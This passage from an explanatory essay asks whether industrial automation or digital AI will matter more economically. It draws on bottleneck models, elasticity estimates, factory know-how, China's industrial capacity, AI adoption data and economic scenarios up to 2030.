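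If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the original pace, production of a million robots a month would slip from the end of 2028 to about the start of 2031. The group has moved its forecasts for digital AI slightly earlier since that assessment. But the robot factories could fall behind schedule even if the software arrived on time.

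## Does industrial automation matter more than general digital intelligence?

Over the next few years, digital AI will probably change the economy more than factory robots will, because more people do mental work than manual work and software spreads faster than machinery. But as mental work becomes cheaper, physical work will limit production more, so industrial automation will become more valuable if digital AI succeeds.

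### Cheap thinking and scarce hands

A building firm with unlimited free designs can still complete only as many houses as its builders have time to build. Economists call the builders a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to the O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

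A simple model has two inputs, mental work *C* and physical work *P*, both set to 1 today. If they have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*)

The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. At 0, production needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so extra designs are useless without extra builders. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

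| Mental work | Physical work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.33 |

The formula treats thinking and robots alike. Unlimited growth in either one, without more of the other, would only double output, so the result is not an argument for putting factories first.

The scarcer input matters more. Once mental work has grown tenfold, doubling it adds only 5% to output, while doubling physical work adds 83%. An economy with plenty of robots and too few engineers would gain more from increasing mental work.

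### How strong is the bottleneck in practice?

For any elasticity *s* below 1, unlimited mental work multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − *w*))^(*s* / (1 − *s*))

where *w* is the weight of mental work. One estimate of *w* comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute run by the AI company Anthropic. They count management, professional, sales and office jobs as mental work, which makes up 62.4% of American employment.

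Estimates of *s* vary more. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and cite published estimates of about 0.3, 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Those studies measured substitution between labour and capital, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on substitution between tasks. The table shows how many times today's output the economy could produce:

| Elasticity | Equal weights, either input unlimited | Mental weight 62.4%, unlimited mental work | Mental weight 62.4%, unlimited physical work |
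|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

With these weights, digital AI could raise output more than robots could at every elasticity, but the weights cover only labour. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages make up 60% of income and that the rest goes to owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. Mental work is then about 37% of all inputs. If all capital counts as physical, the result reverses. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited mental work raises output 1.6-fold, while unlimited physical input raises it 2.7-fold.

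The answer depends on what "industrial automation" includes. Robots that only replace manual workers matter less than AI that replaces office workers, but robots that also build machines and factories matter more, because they increase the supply of capital as well as labor.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example of a tight bottleneck. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. In another of Jones's examples, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. In the formula above, the 2% gain fits an elasticity of 0.5 and the 19% gain fits an elasticity of 0.2. Using 0.2 for both examples would reduce the gain from unlimited software to 0.5%, and using 0.5 for both would raise the gain from unlimited cognitive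 labour to 100%.

The history of computing suggests that the elasticity of substitution is fairly low. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet according to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If firms could easily have used computing in place of other things, that share would probably have grown.

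A small share of income can still come with a large contribution to productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines went on improving, about 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Their estimate depends on ChatGPT's account of which tasks firms automated and when, so the exact percentage is doubtful.

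Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* is far more optimistic, because its author thinks remote work can substitute quite easily for in-person work. It estimates that automating all remote work would double the economy in the most conservative case and multiply it more than tenfold in a case the author considers more likely. If remote and in-person work have equal weights, a tenfold gain requires an elasticity of substitution between them of about 0.77, which is higher than any of the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite.

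None of these estimates comes from an economy in which cognitive work costs almost nothing. Given time, firms might redesign products and buildings to need less physical work, which would raise the elasticity. They might also run into shortages that small changes never exposed. Choosing between an elasticity of 0.3 and one of 0.7 is still largely a judgement, and it changes the estimated gain from 50% to nearly tenfold.

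### Is factory know-how out of AI's reach?

Another argument for industry is that people learn to make things by making them. In Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, Richard Jones contrasts Sam Altman's idea of the future factory, where large numbers of humanoid robots build more humanoids, with his own, where AI helps engineers improve each machine and process step by step.

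His example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced computer chips. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps in its factories without anyone handling it, and the robots that carry it run on wheels. TSMC still employs 84,000 people. More than 80% are graduates, and over half have a master's degree. Much of their knowledge is tacit or a trade secret, so it isn't on the internet.

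The example shows why a million humanoids wouldn't be enough to build a chip industry, but it is weaker evidence that industrial automation matters more than digital intelligence. TSMC has already automated most of the physical handling, and the work left for its staff is largely mental. Better AI could help with that work if TSMC gave it access to the company's records and machines.

Similarly, Richard Jones expects manufacturers to combine machine learning with physics simulations to tune each tool, then link the simulations into a "digital twin", a virtual model of the whole production process. He disagrees with Altman mainly about humanoid robots and runaway growth.

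If factory data is the scarce input, companies that own factories have an advantage over AI laboratories. *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made*, from the TRAILS institute at the University of Maryland, points out that Chinese companies often have research labs close to their factory floors, where they can quickly test and improve AI. An AI laboratory could get the same data through a partnership, but the manufacturer could charge a lot for it.

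In *Manufacturing Matters*, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, applies the idea to whole countries. He says he has "zero direct expertise" in manufacturing, but suspects that skills and suppliers carry over so easily from one product to another that a country can't choose to "win in drones but not in dishwashers". He also expects manufacturing to become relatively more important as AI takes over services, which is the bottleneck argument.

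The chip industry is a counterexample to Collison's claim that a country has to win across the board. As Richard Jones describes, TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which depends on lasers from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss. Taiwan and the Netherlands each lead the world in something very difficult without leading in most other kinds of manufacturing. But both rely on foreign suppliers, so Collison's argument is stronger for a country that wants to do without them.

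### Does industrial capacity decide wars?

Tobin (2025) argues in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that China's factories would let it outproduce the United States in a long war. China's share of the world's gross manufacturing output rose from about 9% in 2001 to 35% in 2020, compared with 12% for the United States. American arms makers also depend on China for rare earths, electronics and some ingredients of explosives.

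Axios' *New Yorker* (2026), a summary of a magazine article, puts China's shipbuilding capacity at 200 times that of the United States. At that ratio, the United States has at most half a percent of the world's capacity, so the figure reflects the near-disappearance of American shipbuilding as much as Chinese strength. The gap still matters in a long war, because a navy that can't replace its losses keeps shrinking.

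Probably the best argument for putting industry first is that an army can't fire a shell that nobody has made, and it may have no time to build a new factory. But industrial strength doesn't depend only on robots. China also has a very large workforce, and many of its factories would be valuable in a war even if they had no robots.

Digital intelligence could also matter more in attack than in production. Charles Jones notes that a chain with weak links gains little when one link gets stronger but can fail when one link breaks. An AI system that was superhuman at software engineering might add only modestly to a country's output, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system. An enemy's power grid or factory software could be vulnerable in the same way. A country with fewer factories might use such attacks to reduce the other side's industrial advantage, though it would still have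 to replace its own lost ships.

### Does China gain more by using AI than by inventing it?

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* contrasts American and Chinese priorities. Officials in Washington have debated whether the government should review powerful AI models before release, while Chinese officials have been asking how quickly companies can build AI into production. Tobin cites a 2024 plan from seven Chinese ministries that calls manufacturing "the main battlefield" for leading the next industrial revolution.

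History gives some support to the Chinese approach. Charles Jones notes that electricity and computers each took around 50 years to change the economy, so the country that invents a technology may not be the first to use it well.

But it isn't clear that China is ahead in using AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of adoption in the two countries give conflicting results, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as adoption. And if wide use is what matters, a country could gain just as much by spreading AI through its hospitals, banks and government departments, where most of its people may work, as through its factories.

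New factories don't guarantee higher productivity. Stackpole reports in *Future manufacturing* that the United States has 12–15% more manufacturing workers than in 2010, but that their real productivity has declined despite an increase in new factories.

### How widely do people use digital AI?

Digital AI has spread quickly. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys from late 2025 in which 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI, although chatbots have had only a few years to spread. Tobin says that only 12% of American factories use advanced robotics, more than 60 years after the first industrial robot started work. The 18% and 12% figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts firms and the other counts factories.

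*Economic impact of AI*, from Epoch AI, reports that in August 2026 one in five American workers said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. Falling prices contribute to this shift. A study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, whose abstract appears in Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (2026), found that the price of AI of a given ability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. No robot maker has cut prices by nearly as much.

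Even so, the effect on the whole economy is still small. Korinek and colleagues approximate the gain in productivity as

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, *m* is the share of work that AI can affect, *d* is how often people use AI for that work, and *a* is the gain from each use, in logarithms. The mid-2026 estimates are 0.14 for *m* and 0.10 for *d*. With 0.35 for *a*, which means about 42% more output from the same effort, the result is about 0.003. By this estimate, AI has so far raised productivity by 0.3%, or less than four months of normal growth.

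A gain of that size is hard to find in national statistics. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in data on jobs, output or productivity. Epoch AI also estimates that national statistics miss most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the United States, and that this omission alone makes American growth look about 0.3 percentage points too low. The lack of a visible boom is therefore weak evidence about what AI will do later.

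Manual workers have hardly started to use AI. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much of a job's working time involves tasks people do with Anthropic's Claude, mental occupations average 0.22 and all others 0.01. An electrician who photographs a faulty fuse box and asks AI what is wrong may well save time, but few seem to do so yet. The data covers only one company's models and dates from late 2025, so actual use is probably higher. Forethought's idea that AI could greatly raise output by directing human workers depends on a kind of use that barely existed in late 2025.

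### What could digital AI add without better robots?

Korinek and colleagues work out three scenarios for the start of 2030. They leave out any rapid progress in robotics, which makes the scenarios a useful test of what digital AI could do alone. The percentages for output and pay are differences from an economy without AI:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
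| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Pay in mental occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios are illustrations, and the researchers attach no probabilities to them. In the substantial scenario, AI that does no physical work adds 8.3% to output in a few years. For comparison, Graetz and Michaels's estimate implies that industrial robots raised output per hour by about 4% over a decade.

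The extreme scenario probably underestimates how hard it would be to build the physical capital it needs. It requires 56% more capital by 2030 than the economy would otherwise have, and people would have to build the data centres, power stations and equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital can grow faster than historical saving rates would allow, because investors around the world can fund computing equipment and companies can build it in a year or two. A shortage of electricians or transformers could easily make that assumption too optimistic.

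As mental work gets cheaper, the remaining work becomes the bottleneck, and employers compete for the people who do it. In the extreme scenario, a warehouse worker who would cost $30.50 an hour without AI costs about $41. A Digit 5 that works one 40-hour shift a week costs about $38 per useful hour, so it would become slightly cheaper than the worker without any improvement in the robot.

Displaced office workers could weaken this effect if many of them took warehouse jobs. The scenario allows for some of them to switch but assumes that changing occupation is hard. If it were easy, manual pay would rise less and employers would have less reason to buy robots.

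### Would AI speed up research?

AI could have a larger effect by speeding up research, including research on robots. But Korinek and colleagues find that by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. This is partly because new ideas take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues also argue that physical tasks hold research back.

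But their model makes a small effect almost inevitable. It sets the research budget as a share of national output and assumes that the budget is spent on the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy buys. In the model, AI therefore helps researchers only as much as it helps the average industry. That may be about right for a drug company that has to run clinical trials, but it is much too low for mathematics or software, where researchers need little more than computers. The model also doesn't allow research to improve AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is probably a lower bound.

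Robotics falls somewhere in between. Researchers can write a new training method at a computer and test it in simulation, but they still need hours of testing with real hands and objects to find out whether it works.

### How long would physical work remain a bottleneck?

Jones and Tonetti expect weak links to delay rapid growth for a long time. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth reaches 13% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result shows how quickly growth accelerates in the model once machines can do the last few tasks.

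Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will come earlier than even the fast version of the model allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks. In a larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

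Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and picking up a cup, tend to be hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which machines automate mental work after about 11 years and physical work after about 92. For most of the time in between, workers still receive around half of all income, because the economy depends on their physical work.

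The 80-year gap comes from assuming that physical tasks need vastly more computing power than mental ones. Today's robots don't support that assumption, since π0 controls several kinds of robot with a much smaller network than RT-2's. Robots are behind mainly because they lack suitable data, a sense of touch and durable hands. Those problems could also take decades to solve, but the timing won't depend on faster computers alone.

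### Are the two really rivals?

Digital AI and industrial automation compete for money. In the extreme scenario, the annual return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3%, so factories pay more to finance machines. For a $200,000 robot, the extra cost is about $3,600 a year. But the same scenario raises the cost of a full-time manual worker by about $20,000 a year, so the robot becomes a better investment as long as it can do the worker's job.

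Industrial automation and general digital intelligence also share much of their technology. VLAs such as RT-2 started out as digital AI, and GPT-6 Astra can already control simulated robot arms. Under Altman's plan, humanoids would build data centres, which would make industrial automation a way to get more digital AI. China's ministries instead treat AI as a way to improve factories.

The simple bottleneck model keeps physical work fixed while mental work grows, so it leaves out the possibility that digital AI could increase physical work. With 100 times as much mental work and the same amount of physical work, output rises 1.98-fold. If the extra mental work also produced robots and better-run factories that tripled the supply of physical work, output would rise 5.8-fold. Nearly all of the difference comes from the added physical work, even though digital AI would have made it possible.
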